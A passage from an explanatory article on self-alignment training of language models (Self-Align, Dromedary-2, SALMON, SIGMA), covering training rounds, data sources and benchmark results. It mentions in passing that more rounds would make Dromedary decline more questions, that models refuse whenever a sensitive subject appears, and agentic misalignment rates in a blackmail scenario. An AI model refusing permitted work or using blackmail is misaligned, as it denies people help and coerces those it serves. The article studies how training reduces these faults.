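| AlpacaEval, wins against text-davinci-003 | 30.7% | 32.0% | 45.5% |

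Nearly all the improvement on MT-Bench came from the new exemplars, while nearly all the improvement on AlpacaEval came from the extra rounds. The gain on TruthfulQA is about two standard errors, and most of it also came from the extra rounds. The change on HHH Eval amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance.

The AlpacaEval result may partly reflect answer length, because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher and the model's answers grew longer in the early rounds. Even so, the results suggest that some improvement was still possible after one pass.

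When the researchers divided the questions into five or seven rounds, written answers improved at first and then got worse, while multiple-choice scores held up better. They offer two explanations. The first is that the exemplars are the only new information in the loop, so once the model has learned from them, it is training on answers it would have given anyway. The second is that each round removes some of the less likely continuations, which does little harm when the model only has to choose an option but makes open-ended answers shorter and more uniform.

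The researchers used the second effect as a warning sign. On a set of multiple-choice questions, they tracked the probability that the model would stop writing instead of choosing an option. That probability jumped from 8.4% to 28.6% in the fifth of seven rounds, and they recommend stopping training when such a jump occurs.

A few rounds with varied exemplars therefore seem better than one, at least for a small model. But stopping after one pass may have been fortunate for Self-Align as published, because more rounds with the same five exemplars would probably have made Dromedary decline even more questions.

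### Machine-written questions and longer answers

For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues replaced the generated questions with about 150,000 existing prompts. About 90,000 came from ShareGPT, the site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and 40,000 from OpenOrca, a large collection that draws on academic language tasks. Another 10,000 each came from Dolly and OpenAssistant. The team kept only the first question from each conversation and had Llama 2 write new answers.

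The team dropped the first stage, which suggests that they no longer thought it worth the trouble. This doesn't mean the generated questions were bad, and Sun and colleagues don't report training Dromedary-2 on them for comparison. The replacement questions were available only because people had shared what they asked ChatGPT. A group building the first assistant of its kind would have no such collection, so machine-written questions would still be useful to them.

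SIGMA gives a more encouraging view of them. Its model writes pairs of scenarios that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has given permission, so that helping is right in one and wrong in the other. A model that refuses whenever it recognises a sensitive subject fails one scenario in each pair. Self-Align had no such exercise.

Before accepting a pair, the SIGMA model also checks that a good answer can meet the grading criteria, that the criteria don't contradict the rules, and that its own first attempt fails on at least one of the two scenarios. When Zhang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on the first drafts of the pairs, agentic misalignment was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% for the checked versions. Almost all of the difference was in the blackmail scenario. Checking that the model's first attempt fails would have been especially useful for Self-Align,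 because its "adversarial" questions included some that LLaMA could almost certainly answer.

Self-Align might also have worked with far fewer questions. SIGMA reduced agentic misalignment from 79.1% to 9.8% with fewer than 1,900 queries, while about 1,900 curated safety examples from outside sources, with help from two other AI models, reduced it only to 27.2%. These results suggest that teaching a set of principles takes fewer than a quarter of a million examples, but they come from a model that was already an assistant, so they don't show how many LLaMA needed to become one.

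Verbose cloning, an extra training stage for getting full answers, held up less well than the generated questions. The team no longer needed it after adding one exemplar from the Vicuna project to the prompt and switching the base model to Llama 2. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a run of Llama 2 with the old prompt or LLaMA-65B with the new one.

Dromedary-2 then went through SALMON, a reinforcement learning stage in which a reward model scored answers against written principles. The reward model was trained partly on 160,000 human preferences. After this stage, Dromedary-2's MT-Bench score rose from 6.91 to 7.37. The team had dropped verbose cloning but still encouraged longer answers to general questions by adding a reward bonus for length. For reasoning problems, it penalized longer answers.
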